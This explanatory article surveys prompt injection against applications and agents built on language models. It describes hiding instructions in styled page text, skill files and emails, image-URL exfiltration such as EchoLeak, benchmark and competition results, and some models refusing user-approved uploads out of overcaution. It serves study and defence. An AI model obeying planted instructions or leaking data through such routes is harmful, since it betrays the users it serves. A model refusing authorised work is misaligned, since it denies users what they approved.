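# Prompt injection and hidden instructions in applications built on language models

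## How text from outside becomes an instruction

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. An attacker writes an instruction into text that the model will receive, and the model follows it as though the developer or the user had given it. Sometimes the attacker types the text into a chat box. Security specialists worry most about cases where the text is in a web page, email or document that somebody else has asked the software to handle, often placed where that person cannot see it. The problem got its name in September 2022. Developers have since found ways to make such attacks harder, but no way to rule them out.

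Prompt injection targets *LLM-integrated applications*, which are programs that send text to a language model and use the reply. Examples include a search engine that answers in full sentences and a browser sidebar that summarises the open page. A model that can also take actions, such as browsing, sending mail or running code, is an *agent*, and the functions it can call are its *tools*.

### One request, from page to answer

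Suppose a user opens a council website and asks an assistant to summarise the page. The application adds the request to its *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and then fetches the page. The web server returns HTML, in which tags mark headings, paragraphs and images, along with scripts and CSS, the rules that set colour, size and position. A browser turns this source code into the page a person sees. A language model mostly needs the words, so a program called an extractor keeps the words and discards most of the rest. The application puts the extracted text into the *context*, the single sequence of text from which the model works. The model then continues that sequence to produce the summary.

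OpenAI (2025) documented the last steps for its gpt-oss models. Every message in the context begins with a marker that names its role: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. If instructions conflict, the model should prioritize them in that order, with tool output last. When the model needs outside information, it writes a call to a tool and stops. The application runs the tool, appends the result as a tool message and returns the whole sequence to the model. But the markers are themselves tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes one after another. *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens".

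Applications differ in which model reads a fetched web page. In *The limits of Claude's web access*, Saxton (2026) reports that Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, usually gives the page to a separate model call and passes only the result to the main model. Saxton interprets this partly as a safety measure, since it keeps untrusted text away from the model that can use tools. The independent project Agent Ecosystem Testing found no separate call in the web-fetching tool Anthropic offers to programmers, which places the page directly in the main model's context.

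### What the extractor keeps

Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, followed six instructions along this path. On 15 September 2026 Saxton briefly published an imitation council page about bin collections, with an annual subscription of £52, that contained the instructions for any AI system reading it. One was in an HTML comment, a note in the source code that browsers do not display. Another was in an image's alt text, the description that a screen reader reads aloud. Three were hidden in the body of the page by styling: a block with its display switched off, white text on a white background, and an element one pixel in size. The sixth was visible, written as a note to any AI assistant. Together, the instructions called for a false statement that the subscription was free, an email sending Saxton's configuration files to an outsider, a new file, a new task, a second agent and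 the running of a command.

The comment and the alt text never reached a model. The other four arrived as ordinary page text, no different from the collection days.

An extractor of this kind collects the text nodes in the HTML source, which are the stretches of words between tags, and does not apply the CSS. The rule that makes a sentence white is separate from the sentence, so the extractor drops the rule and keeps the sentence as ordinary text. Comments and alt text were both left out because a comment is not a text node and alt text is an attribute inside the image's tag. MDN's *Node*, a reference page for web programmers, describes two standard ways of getting text out of a page. The property textContent returns the text of every element, hidden or not, and skips comments. The property innerText takes styling into account and leaves out hidden elements, but it would still return white-on-white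 text, because a browser counts that text as displayed.

Tools differ in how much hidden text they pass to the model. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark for hidden text in PDF files, notes that HTML comments survive when an application supplies a page's raw text to the model. *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (2025) tried eight hiding places on page summaries, including comments, alt text and description tags. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of live websites, also searched HTTP headers, which are sent with a page but not displayed on it. By contrast, Arcjet's *Can AI assistants actually read your documentation* found that some assistants evaluate stylesheets and remove hidden elements before the model gets the text.

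Office files have the same gap between what a person sees and what a model gets. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) describes a report containing a false claim of security certification that Word had marked as hidden text. Two extractors passed the claim on as normal report content. The paper also describes the opposite fault, where an extractor reads only the main body of a manual and drops the footers, including a pressure limit that a human reviewer would have relied on.

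Hiding text on a page therefore conceals it only from people. Once the text is in the model's context, nothing marks which sentences were white on white, and Saxton's visible note looked no different from the invisible ones. The model does not necessarily act on such text. Saxton asked about the bins by three routes, one of them a research agent that could run commands and send email. All three gave the right price, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and did not follow them. Saxton checked afterwards and found no new file, task, email or agent. This test covered one page and one home-built system, and Saxton does not rely on the result because the next page will use different wording.

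### One sequence, no enforced boundary

Conventional secure software is designed to keep code and data apart, but a language model receives both its instructions and the material it is given to read as natural language in one sequence. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that separators, role labels and written warnings are useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. They are themselves more text in the model's context. Marking a passage as tool output may make the model more likely to treat it as information, but no mechanism behind the marker stops the passage from affecting what the model does next.

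Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much role labels affect a model's internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier to tell from that activity which marker surrounded a passage. Because the words were the same throughout, the classifier could learn only from the differences the markers made. They then applied it to messages that real users had written to chatbots, relabelled as tool output. If the models went by labels, the classifier should have identified these messages as tool text. Instead, how the text sounded outweighed its label. Across four models, the classifier put the probability of user text at 76 to 88% and that of tool text at no more than 20%.

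Ye and colleagues also found that the more strongly an injected command registered as user text, the more often an agent carried it out. They tested four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the finding may not apply to the largest commercial systems. A model may ignore a planted command because it registers the passage as outside material, which would also protect it against new wordings. Or it may ignore the command because the command resembles attacks from its training, which Ye and colleagues argue is usually the reason in current models. Saxton's three clean results fit either explanation.

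Some researchers want to build the distinction between instructions and data into the model itself. An ordinary model converts a token into the same list of numbers, its embedding, whether the token belongs to an instruction or to data. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes rotating the embeddings of data so that they differ from those of instructions from the first step of processing, and reports better separation even without special safety training. Although the rotation guarantees a difference in the input, how the model uses that difference still depends on what it has learned.

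### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) classifies prompt injections by whether the application's user is the attacker or the victim. In *direct* prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types text that overrides the developer's wishes, for instance to extract the system prompt. In *indirect* prompt injection, the attacker puts the instruction in outside content, which the application brings in while working for the victim. A single poisoned page can affect every user whose assistant retrieves it, with no further effort from the attacker.

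*Jailbreaking* means getting a model to do something that its training or its developer has taught it to refuse. People often use the term interchangeably with prompt injection, and one passage of text can do both. Brodt and colleagues treat them as separate steps, in which injection gets an instruction into the context and a jailbreak gets the model past its refusal. Some attacks need only the injection. An email assistant routinely forwards messages, so it may not refuse an injected request to forward one more. A user who uses role-play to get forbidden advice from a chatbot has jailbroken it without any outside text.

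### How the problem came to light

According to Rijo's *Explaining prompt injection* (2026), the company Preamble privately reported the weakness to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, calling it "command injection". The public learned of it that September, when the data scientist Riley Goodside posted demonstrations with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate into French a passage that contained a line with an instruction to ignore the request and write a different sentence. GPT-3 wrote that sentence, and did so again when Goodside warned in the prompt that the passage might contain tricks.

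The next day, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He explained that the trick mattered because developers were building products by joining their own instructions and their customers' text into one string. Three days later, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that replied to posts about remote work, and users soon got it to repeat its own instructions.

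In these early cases the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) considered what an attacker could do to somebody else's assistant, and introduced the term indirect prompt injection. The attacker could plant text where a search would find it or in code that other programmers import, or email it to an inbox that an assistant reads. Users could also deliver the text themselves. In one exploit, a website added an instruction to whatever a visitor copied, so that the visitor unknowingly pasted it into ChatGPT. This case is hard to classify as direct or indirect injection because the user enters the attacker's words, and links that fill in a prompt raise the same difficulty.

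Greshake and colleagues tested the idea on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the Edge browser, and found that instructions invisible to the user affected the model. They also demonstrated attacks on code-completion tools and on test applications they had built on GPT-4. They showed that such attacks were possible, but left the question of how often they happen to later work. Their broader argument, that processing text retrieved from strangers resembles running a stranger's program, has lasted better than the particular exploits.

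### SQL injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack on websites that keep their records in a database. A vulnerable site builds a database query by joining a fixed command to whatever a visitor typed into a form. A visitor can type characters that end the expected value and begin a new command, making the database run that command, for instance to delete a table. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database treats the text as a value whatever it contains.

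Willison at first hoped for a model that would take instructions through one parameter and data through another. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already offered a model with separate fields for the two, and that injection still worked through the data field. Within the week, *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022) contrasted SQL injection, which any competent engineer can defeat, with prompt injection, which had no reliable solution. By April 2023, Willison had added a note to the original post calling the two-parameter idea extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

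*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C and published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the fullest account of where the comparison fails. A database engine executes instructions and stores data as separate operations, so a fix can address the root cause by keeping the two apart. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Training, filtering and labelling add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks, so David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully fixable in the way SQL injection is. The danger is that engineers who think in terms of SQL injection will look for an equivalent patch and believe a vendor who offers to sell them one.

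Brodt and colleagues object to the comparison with SQL injection for other reasons. They accept that the two attacks share a root cause, the failure to separate instructions from input. But SQL injection gives the same result each time and mostly stays inside the database. An injected prompt can arrive as text, image or sound, may work on one attempt and fail on the next, and can use every permission the application has. The comparison therefore identifies the cause correctly but misleads about the fix and the possible damage.

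David C prefers another idea from computer security, the *confused deputy*, a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of web security, also groups prompt injection with confused-deputy attacks. An email assistant, for instance, has permission to read the whole inbox and send messages from it. A stranger has permission to do neither, but can send email to that inbox. In a conventional program, designers can fix this flaw, for example by having the program check who authorized each request. A language model cannot make that check reliably, so David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". In the worst case, the attacker gets whatever access the model's tools provide.

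The deputy comparison also has a limit, because some injections don't misuse any authority. For example, an injection can make a summary falsely state that a £52 subscription is free. This requires no tools or permissions, and it misleads any user who trusts the summary.

### Carriers and aims

Attackers want roughly four things from an injection: an altered answer, an unwanted action, *exfiltration* (sending a user's private data to someone who should not have it), or a lasting bias. They create a lasting bias through *memory*, the facts and preferences that some assistants store and reuse in later conversations. An attacker can pursue several of these aims at once. Willison (2026) describes how Ayush Paul got Claude to leak private information in an application that combined a hostile page, stored memories and a tool for opening web addresses in one context. The table shows which aims each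 carrier suits best.

| Carrier | Where the instruction sits | Main aims | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | Page text, visible or styled out of sight | Altered answer; unwanted action | Saxton's planted claim that the bin subscription was free |
| Markup | Comments, alt text, description tags, headers | Altered answer | The page summaries in *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* |
| Document | Hidden text in Word files, PDFs and CVs | Altered answer | A CV with a concealed order to approve the candidate, from David C |
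| Image | Words or patterns in the pixels | Altered answer; unwanted action | A prompt that Greshake and colleagues concealed in a picture |
| Tool output | Emails, invitations and pages that a tool returns to an agent | Unwanted action; exfiltration | An emailed invitation that could expose data and switch on a boiler, cited by Ye and colleagues |
| Memory | A stored note that the assistant reuses | Lasting bias; exfiltration | An injection that copies itself into memory and so persists across sessions, from Greshake and colleagues |
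| Link | A prompt that the link places in the user's input box | Altered answer; lasting bias if the assistant stores it | A user who sends a prompt that someone else wrote |

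## Laboratory tests of injection attacks

Saxton's three clean results came from one page and one home-built system. To measure how often attacks succeed, researchers build a test that they can repeat hundreds or thousands of times on different models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical scenario. The user asks the agent to check an inbox for urgent messages. The injected task is to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so that the user misses the deadline. The injection is in the body of a marketing email, which an outsider could plausibly write. Afterwards, a program checks the agent's tool calls to see whether it marked the deadline email as read.

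### What the percentages mean

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the model carried out the injected instructions. Researchers should also report how often the model completes the user's task, both with and without an attack.

Suppose an agent gets 100 tasks. With clean emails, it completes 90. With an injection in every inbox, it completes 70 and carries out the injected task 20 times. Its attack success rate is 20%, and its task success rate is 90% without attack and 70% under attack. The agent completes 20 fewer tasks under attack, but these may not be the 20 cases in which the attacker succeeded, because an agent may notice an injection and stop halfway, which protects the inbox but leaves the user's task unfinished. An agent that never opened its email would have an attack success rate of 0%, but it couldn't complete any task that requires reading email.

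An agent can follow an attacker's instructions and still complete the user's task. Suppose 20 of 100 attacks succeed, and in 12 of those the user also receives the summary they asked for, so they have little reason to look further. A test that counts every successful attack would report a rate of 20%, while one that counts only those 12 would report 12%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) used both rules on one benchmark. Human competitors had to make the agent complete both the user's task and the attacker's, while automated attacks needed only the attacker's. Readers should check which rule was used before comparing two rates, even from the same paper.

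Agents also fail when no one is attacking them. To check for this, *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), which introduces the StakeBench benchmark for web-browsing agents, ran 60 of its cases three times each with the injection removed. For every pairing of agent and model, both failure measures were higher under attack, one of them by 16 to 27 percentage points. Most of the failures in the main results therefore came from the injections.

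### A formal definition

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023; published at USENIX Security 2024) gave the first formal definition of prompt injection. It treats a task as an instruction *s* plus some data *x*. The application joins the two, written *s* ⊕ *x*, and the model *f* returns the answer *f*(*s* ⊕ *x*). In the paper's running example, *s* is an instruction to say whether a job applicant has at least three years' experience with a certain programming library, and *x* is the text of the applicant's CV.

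The attacker has a task too, with its own instruction *s′* and data *x′*. The attacker cannot change *s*, which belongs to the user or the developer, but can replace *x* with a doctored version:

*x̃* = *A*(*x*, *s′*, *x′*)

Here *A* is the attack, a method for combining the original data with the injected task. A prompt injection attack is any such change to *x* that makes the application accomplish the injected task instead of the user's. The attack has worked if the applicant adds a line to the CV and the model answers yes whatever else the CV contains.

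To measure success, Liu and colleagues compare the model's answer under attack with *y′*, the correct answer to the injected task, and average over many pairs of examples. They call the result the *attack success value*. For yes-or-no and labelling tasks it is the average of

*M*(*f*(*s* ⊕ *A*(*x*, *s′*, *x′*)), *y′*)

where *M* is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. One difficulty is that a model may obey the injection and then get the attacker's task wrong. A second measure, the *matching rate*, therefore replaces *y′* with *f*(*s′* ⊕ *x′*), the answer the same model gives when someone asks it to do the injected task directly. A model that labels 80% of spam correctly and obeys every injection would have an attack success value of 0.8 and a matching rate of 1.

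Liu and colleagues used each of seven language tasks, such as spam detection, grammar correction and summarisation, as both the user's task and the injected task, which gave 49 combinations. Across ten models, their strongest attack had an average attack success value of 0.62 and a matching rate of 0.78. On GPT-4, simply appending the injected task to the data scored 0.62, and the best single trick raised that only to 0.70. These models date from 2023, so the figures are out of date. The notation is still used, although the words "instead of" fit agents badly, because someone attacking an email assistant would usually prefer it to finish the user's task as well.

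### From fixed tests to newer ones

*PIArena* (2026) divides benchmarks into general language tasks, like those of Liu and colleagues, and agent scenarios, which are often complicated to set up. The best-known early agent benchmarks are AgentDojo and InjecAgent, both from 2024. Both test tool-calling agents with injections placed in the tools' output. AgentDojo pairs user tasks with injection tasks and scores the agent's actions automatically, and InjecAgent sorts its attacks by type of harm.

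Fixed tests of this kind have lost much of their value for the newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness evaluations, so the scores do little to distinguish a good model from a better one. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise describes models as increasingly robust to known static attacks. A near-perfect score may show only that a model recognises wordings that have been public for years. Ye and colleagues raised the same doubt about agents that ignore planted commands.

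Test builders have responded partly by drawing attacks from different sources. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) notes that other web-agent tests rely largely on attacks written for testing, and it uses mainly injections observed in production. One set of 5,200 trials used only instructions found on live web pages. *BrowseSafe++* also pairs each attacked page with a matching clean one. Without such pairs, a detector may score well by relying on an irrelevant difference between attacked and ordinary pages.

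*CrackedPDFs* tests whether a detector can tell which PDF files carry an injection. The benchmark has 29,322 files, derived from 4,983 computer-generated one-page documents such as invoices, memos and syllabuses. Of these files, 9,774 carry a hidden instruction, for example one placed off the page or set in white or tiny type. The rest are clean originals or harmless variants of the same documents. No assistant reads the files, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the attacks succeed.

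A simple classifier that used only word frequencies scored perfectly. It relied on the marker text and stock phrases that the generator put around its injections, which a real attacker would have no reason to include. PromptGuard, a detector from Meta that also received only extracted text, caught about a quarter of the injected files. A third detector combined the text, stripped of those markers, with evidence about how the PDF draws it on the page. It caught 971 of 973 injected files and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless ones. This is a strong result, but the pages were synthetic and came from a known generator, and the attackers did not adapt. On one unfamiliar hiding method, which spells out the instruction as an acrostic, the detector ranked the injected file above its harmless twin in 42% of pairs, slightly worse than chance.

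### Skill files

A *skill* is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that extends what an agent can do, for instance by explaining how to produce presentations. The agent sees a short description of each installed skill and opens the full file when a task seems to need it. Users mostly install skills that other people wrote, and few read them closely. An injected instruction in an email appears where the model expects information, but a skill file consists of instructions, so a model that refused to follow them could not use the skill.

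*SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 202 pairs, each made up of an injection and a user task, across 23 skills. Thirty of the injections call for actions no user could want, such as encrypting the user's files and deleting the originals. Whether another 41 are harmful depends on the circumstances. For example, an instruction to upload a copy of every edited document to a certain server might be a company's backup policy or theft. For each of these 41, the researchers wrote one policy that authorises the action and another that forbids it, and placed one, the other or neither in the agent's system prompt. The agent should comply when the policy authorises the action.

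The table gives the results for the plainly harmful injections. The second column shows how often at least one of five attempts succeeded with the injection placed on different lines of the skill file. Schmotz and colleagues used different subsets of injections and different judges for the two columns, so the increases are approximate.

| Model | Success in a single run | Success at one or more of five positions |
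|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |

The context-dependent injections succeeded more often when the agent had no policy to consult, from 41% of the time with Haiku 4.5 to 79% with Gemini 3 Flash. It is debatable how many of those cases were failures, since nothing in the agent's context marked the upload as theft. The tests with policies are easier to interpret. Averaged over three models, agents carried out the action in 47% of cases with no policy, 26% when a policy forbade it, and 43% when a policy expressly allowed it. Some models apparently became more cautious at any mention of security, even permission, and did not do work that their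 users had approved.

All of these models date from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones have since replaced most of them. Their scores are better evidence of how hard the problem is than of what a user would encounter today.

### Paying people to attack

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public competitions with cash prizes because a fixed list of attack texts cannot show what a determined person would try next. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025, in which people used direct and indirect injection against 22 anonymised models. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4%. The news site The Decoder reported that indirect injections worked 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. Both rates are higher than the overall rate per attempt, so they must have been calculated differently, and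 the gap between them is more informative than either number.

The largest competition on indirect injection alone took place later that year, with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several developers as partners. Dziemian (2026) describes it as the largest with a dual objective, meaning that the attacker had to get the harmful action carried out and keep the agent's final reply from revealing it. In most scenarios a program checked the action, and a language model graded the reply for concealment. Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. Eighteen scenarios involved agents that call tools, fifteen programming agents, and eight agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard.

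Dziemian and colleagues report that every model was vulnerable to some attacks, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 8,648 successful attacks were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions, since participants could see the result of an attack and submit it for judging only if it seemed promising. Attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

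The ranking also differs from the one for skill files. Haiku 4.5 was the most robust model in the table above but the weakest of the three Claude models in the competition, with an attack success rate of 1.3%. Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 1.0% in the competition and 46.3% in the skill-file test. Part of the difference arises because the competition's denominator includes all of the participants' idle experiments. Another part probably arises because an agent is supposed to obey its skill files. A robustness figure measured in one setting may therefore not hold in another.

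Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger collection of successful attacks may also contain one attack repeated many times. The organisers of the competition removed exact duplicates, but an attack with a few words changed still counted as new. One group of 63 successes consisted of near-identical texts, all from one person. Their shared template presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, and it worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

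Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model to see which ones transferred. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker with access to a strong model can therefore prepare texts for use against weaker ones, and a developer who tests only with attacks taken from weak models will overestimate how secure their application is. The rerun also included Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. It was vulnerable to 16% of the attacks, compared with 45% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

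According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the competition had further rounds in 2026, the latest in August. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported $300,000 in prizes for the version that opened in October. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists a November 2026 challenge with 24 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan does not present these as injection rates, so they cannot be compared with the earlier figures, but they suggest that the gap between the strongest and weakest models remains wide.

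### What moves the rate

The wording of an attack matters less than people often assume. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the competition's attempts into 27 strategies. The most successful, imitating the model's own reasoning, worked 4.3% of the time. Telling the model to switch off its critical judgement worked 4.1% of the time, and offering rewards or threatening punishment worked 4.0% of the time. The average for all attempts was 3.2%. The success of imitated reasoning fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models infer who is speaking from how a passage sounds. However, its lead over the other strategies was small, and most of the models had their reasoning mode switched off, so the lead may not hold for models that reason before they answer.

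The carrier and the tools available make a larger difference. In the competition, attacks on tool-calling agents succeeded 4.8% of the time, on computer-operating agents 3.1% and on programming agents 2.5%. The order varied by model. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it was operating a computer, nearly twice the rate when it was calling tools. These settings differ in several ways, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the programming scenarios, which they based on real transcripts, may have looked more like the models' safety training.

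Schmotz and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of where an injection is placed. They put the harmful step either in the text of the skill file or in a script that the file instructed the agent to run. Context-dependent injections succeeded 54% of the time in text and 72% in a script. Plainly harmful ones succeeded 54% of the time in text and 63% in a script. In many cases the agent ran the script without opening it first.

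Moving the injection to different lines of the skill file changed the outcome considerably, but changing the user's task made no statistically significant difference. Average success rose from 39% to 53% when the attacker could also write one sentence in the skill's short description, which the agent receives in its system prompt before the user asks for anything.

The evidence is mixed on whether injections work better when they resemble the user's task, as they should if odd requests are easier to notice. Haiku 4.5 carried out 8.5% of the plainly harmful injections and 41% of those that could pass as normal procedure. In the comparison of text with scripts, however, the two kinds succeeded equally often when written as text. The competition did not test the effect of resemblance because all its harmful actions were close to the agent's current work, and its organisers left that variable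 for later.

Repeated attempts make a successful attack more likely, but a simple calculation can overstate how much. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5%, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 63%. People made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, or some 324 for each of the 37 scenarios. If they had spread their attempts evenly and each attempt had the same chance, attacks should have succeeded in about 30 scenarios, but they succeeded in only 13. Successes were evidently concentrated in scenarios where the model was weak or the attackers were persistent, and persistence helps far more in some situations than in others.

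All these tests assume that the model receives the planted text. In the competition's inbox scenario, for example, the marketing email is already in the inbox. Many real systems instead search a large collection and give the model only the few documents that best match the user's question. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, planted ordinary injections in 11 standard collections, covering subjects such as news, finance and science, and asked natural questions. The search never returned the planted text. Even an injection that succeeded 50% of the time in the laboratory would fail if the search didn't retrieve it.

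Chang and colleagues also showed that an attacker who tailors text to the search system can get it retrieved almost every time, without inside access to that system. In one of their tests, a single prepared email led agents built on GPT-4o to send out secret login keys in about 80% of trials, after the user asked an everyday question about a common topic. The retrieval step therefore protects mainly against attackers who don't tailor their text, who probably fail at that step far more often than benchmarks suggest.

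### From a laboratory rate to real harm

None of these figures measures how often injections happen. Participants in the competition could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew the exact action that would count as success, while a stranger sending an email knows neither the conversation nor that action. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability and warn against reading them as measures of security in real use.

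Laboratory tests measure how often injections succeed, but the number of successful attacks also depends on how often agents encounter injections, which the tests don't measure. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 outside items a day, one item in 10,000 carries an injection, and 0.5% of injections succeed. That agent would suffer one successful attack in about 2,000 days, and a million such agents would suffer 500 a day in total. If injections were a hundred times rarer, the million agents would suffer five a day.

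The tests also don't establish how much effort an attacker will spend. A few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the competition's results. Four of the five templates that worked across several scenarios and models each came from a single participant. Tests in which every attack fails are hard to interpret for the same reason. Willison (2026), writing about a case in which 6,000 attempts had failed, accepted that training has made injection much harder but saw no guarantee against a more sophisticated approach. If independent, 6,000 failures would put the success rate below roughly 0.05% with 95% confidence, but only for further attempts by similar people using similar methods.

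The competition also left out slow attacks, since it gave the attacker one text and the agent one turn. In practice, an injection may make an assistant save a note to its memory that takes effect weeks later. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions, although several of the papers demonstrate such attacks.

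Finally, most of these tests measure a model with simulated tools or a standard agent rather than a complete commercial product. A product may ask the user before sending an email, filter what the model reads or block unknown web addresses, any of which could stop an attack that works on the model alone. It may also hold real passwords and years of correspondence, so a single successful attack could do more harm than many in the laboratory. Gray Swan's latest bug bounty is closer to these conditions because, according to *Beam Model Technical Report*, it invites the public to spend three weeks attacking the agent software that companies run in production.

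## Flaws disclosed in AI products

Security researchers also attack finished products, with the vendor's filters and permissions in place. They usually report a flaw to the vendor privately, allow time for a fix and then publish. Many flaws also get a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and a severity score out of 10.

### An email that Copilot read

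EchoLeak, or CVE-2025-32711, is the best documented of these flaws. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's own material. For each question, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats, and adds whatever looks relevant to the model's context. Outsiders without access to Copilot can still send email to the mailboxes it searches.

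Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how researchers at Aim Security got Copilot to leak sensitive information. They sent a user an email with instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in the context and add it to a web address on their server. When the user later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, and its answer included an image at that address. The browser automatically tried to load the image, and the request sent the information to the researchers' server. An attacker could have obtained anything in the context this way, including the earlier conversation.

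Chang and colleagues found that retrieval systems rarely select ordinary injections. Aim's researchers wrote their email to match questions on many workplace subjects, and in their demonstration Copilot retrieved it for several such questions.

Ravia calls the attack *zero-click* because the victim does not have to open the email or click a link. The victim does have to ask Copilot a question that brings the email into the context, but this is a small obstacle in an office that uses Copilot every day. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product, in which an email made Copilot gather data from the inbox, but the data was not sent out until the user clicked a link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. Flaws that start from a link to a prefilled prompt, such as Reprompt, also require a click.

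*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces how several of Microsoft's safeguards against such a leak failed. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, but it missed an email that read like a request to its human recipient. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognise every kind of link. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address on request. Each safeguard checked a surface feature, such as an email's wording or a link's format, and none changed the underlying design, which put a stranger's email and confidential files in one context and relied on the model to treat them differently.

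Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The details became public on 11 June. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. In the public record, reproduced by GCVE (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists exploitation as "none".

### Private data, outside text and a way out

Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack that had already appeared in a dozen products. Each product had access to private data, received text from an attacker, and could send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". A leak needs all three parts, so removing any one of them would stop an attack like EchoLeak.

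If Copilot could read the stranger's email but nothing confidential, the model might still follow the instructions and the browser might still load the image, but the image's address would contain nothing worth stealing. If Copilot instead left strangers' email out of the context whenever it searched internal files, the instructions would not reach the model. Reddy and Gujral recommend a separation of this kind, and write that Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to restrict the use of outside messages. The drawback is that the assistant may miss a customer's email that contains the answer.

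Those two cases are thought experiments, but Aim's researchers saw what happens when the data has no way to leave. At one stage, the browser blocked an image from an unapproved server, so the leak failed. The model had followed the injected instructions and included the secret in its answer, but the answer appeared on the screen of an employee who was entitled to read it. The data got out only when the researchers found an approved service that would forward the request.

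Injections meant to do something else, such as produce a false summary, don't need all three parts, so a product that never leaks data can still mislead its user.

It is also hard to be sure that every route for leaking data is closed. In December 2026 the same team, by then part of the network security company Cato Networks, disclosed in Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) three more zero-click leaks from Microsoft 365 Copilot. All three again began with an email. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, and code that Copilot ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to block outgoing traffic. Microsoft fixed the flaws between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used them.

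Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes researchers at Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells AI security, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But its researchers had twice compromised Copilot by sending it an email, which supports the conclusion at least for that product.

### Browsers that act as the user

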